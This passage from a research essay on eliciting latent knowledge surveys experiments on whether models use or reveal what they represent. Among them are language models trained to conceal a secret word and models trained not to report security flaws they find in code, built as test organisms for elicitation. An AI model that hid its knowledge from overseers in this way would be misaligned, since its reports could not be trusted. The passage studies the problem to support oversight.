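All of these benefits depend on a predictor that keeps records of bodies. An approach with this requirement doesn't meet ARC's standard, since ARC wants a strategy that works however training shapes the predictor. It could still be useful to a developer who can choose the architecture.

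### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

Infants who look longer when a hidden object does something impossible may still fail to search for a hidden toy, so not all of their responses use what they represent about hidden objects. Similarly, a predictor might keep track of a stolen diamond while the reporter's answers depend on something else.

Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025), in *Pixels to Principles*, found a possible example in models that combine a vision network with a language model. They showed the models short simulated videos from GRASP and asked whether the events were physically plausible. No model scored above 54%. Guessing gives 50%, and people score about 80%. The models did much better on questions about colour, shape, movement and direction, where the largest version of Qwen 2.5 VL averaged 99.7% with the best method of reading its answers.

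Ballout and colleagues then trained probes on the models' internal activity. They conclude that the vision networks capture signs of whether an event in GRASP is plausible, but that the language models don't use them effectively. On the harder IntPhys 2, probes did no better than chance on either the vision networks or the language models, so the failure there may have started with the vision networks.

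The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on labelled videos from the same collection and the language models were not. A probe might have learned to recognise visual details that happened to accompany implausible events. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones. Xie and Alanwar's experiment with a ball in a closed box showed a similar gap between the encoder and predictor of a single video system.

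*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) connects ELK with video more directly. A network trained to classify human actions gave the correct label, "bowling", to two clips, one in which the ball hit the pins and one in which it went into the gutter. The difference between the network's internal responses to the two clips grew from about 75 at layer 5 to over 250 in the last layer, which Chereddy interprets as hidden knowledge of the outcome. But Chereddy used only one pair of clips, and any two clips differ in many ways. A probe could tell them apart perfectly from the first layer onwards, which Chereddy attributes to superficial differences. The outcome was also visible in the clips, so a person could have identified it without the network's help.

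Most of the other recent experiments concern text or computer code. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) trained language models to hint at a secret word without saying it, then examined which words each layer favoured. In one example, the probability of the secret word, "smile", peaked at around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) introduced three families of models with secrets. Some methods of questioning the models or examining their internal activity made an auditor more likely to discover the secrets. Finke (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained models not to report security flaws they find in code, as a harder test for elicitation methods.

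In these experiments, the researchers know what a model is hiding, so they can check whether a method finds it. But the secret word is already in the model's vocabulary, so the experiments don't test the part of ELK that shared objects are meant to help with, which is working out how an unfamiliar variable corresponds to a human concept.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes another approach. It tells a language model during training how good the oversight is, aiming to later draw out what the model knows about an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center had considered similar proposals to train on increasingly careful evaluators and extrapolate to better ones. It objected that a model might learn only how the evaluators in its training data behave, and then give bad answers when asked about a better one.

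None of these experiments tests the fourth premise. Researchers could test it by training two predictors on the same scenes, one with records of bodies and one without. They would then train a reporter for each predictor on scenes that people can label, and compare the reporters' answers about hidden thefts, swaps and spoofed camera feeds. An example from Friedl and colleagues suggests another test. A drone measures its surroundings with lasers. People receive the same measurements but can't interpret them, so the drone's AI may know more than they do about the shapes and distances of nearby objects. Researchers could run this test in a simulated room, where they would know the right answers. However, the Alignment Research Center warns that a reporter that translates directly in a simulation might not do so in the real world.
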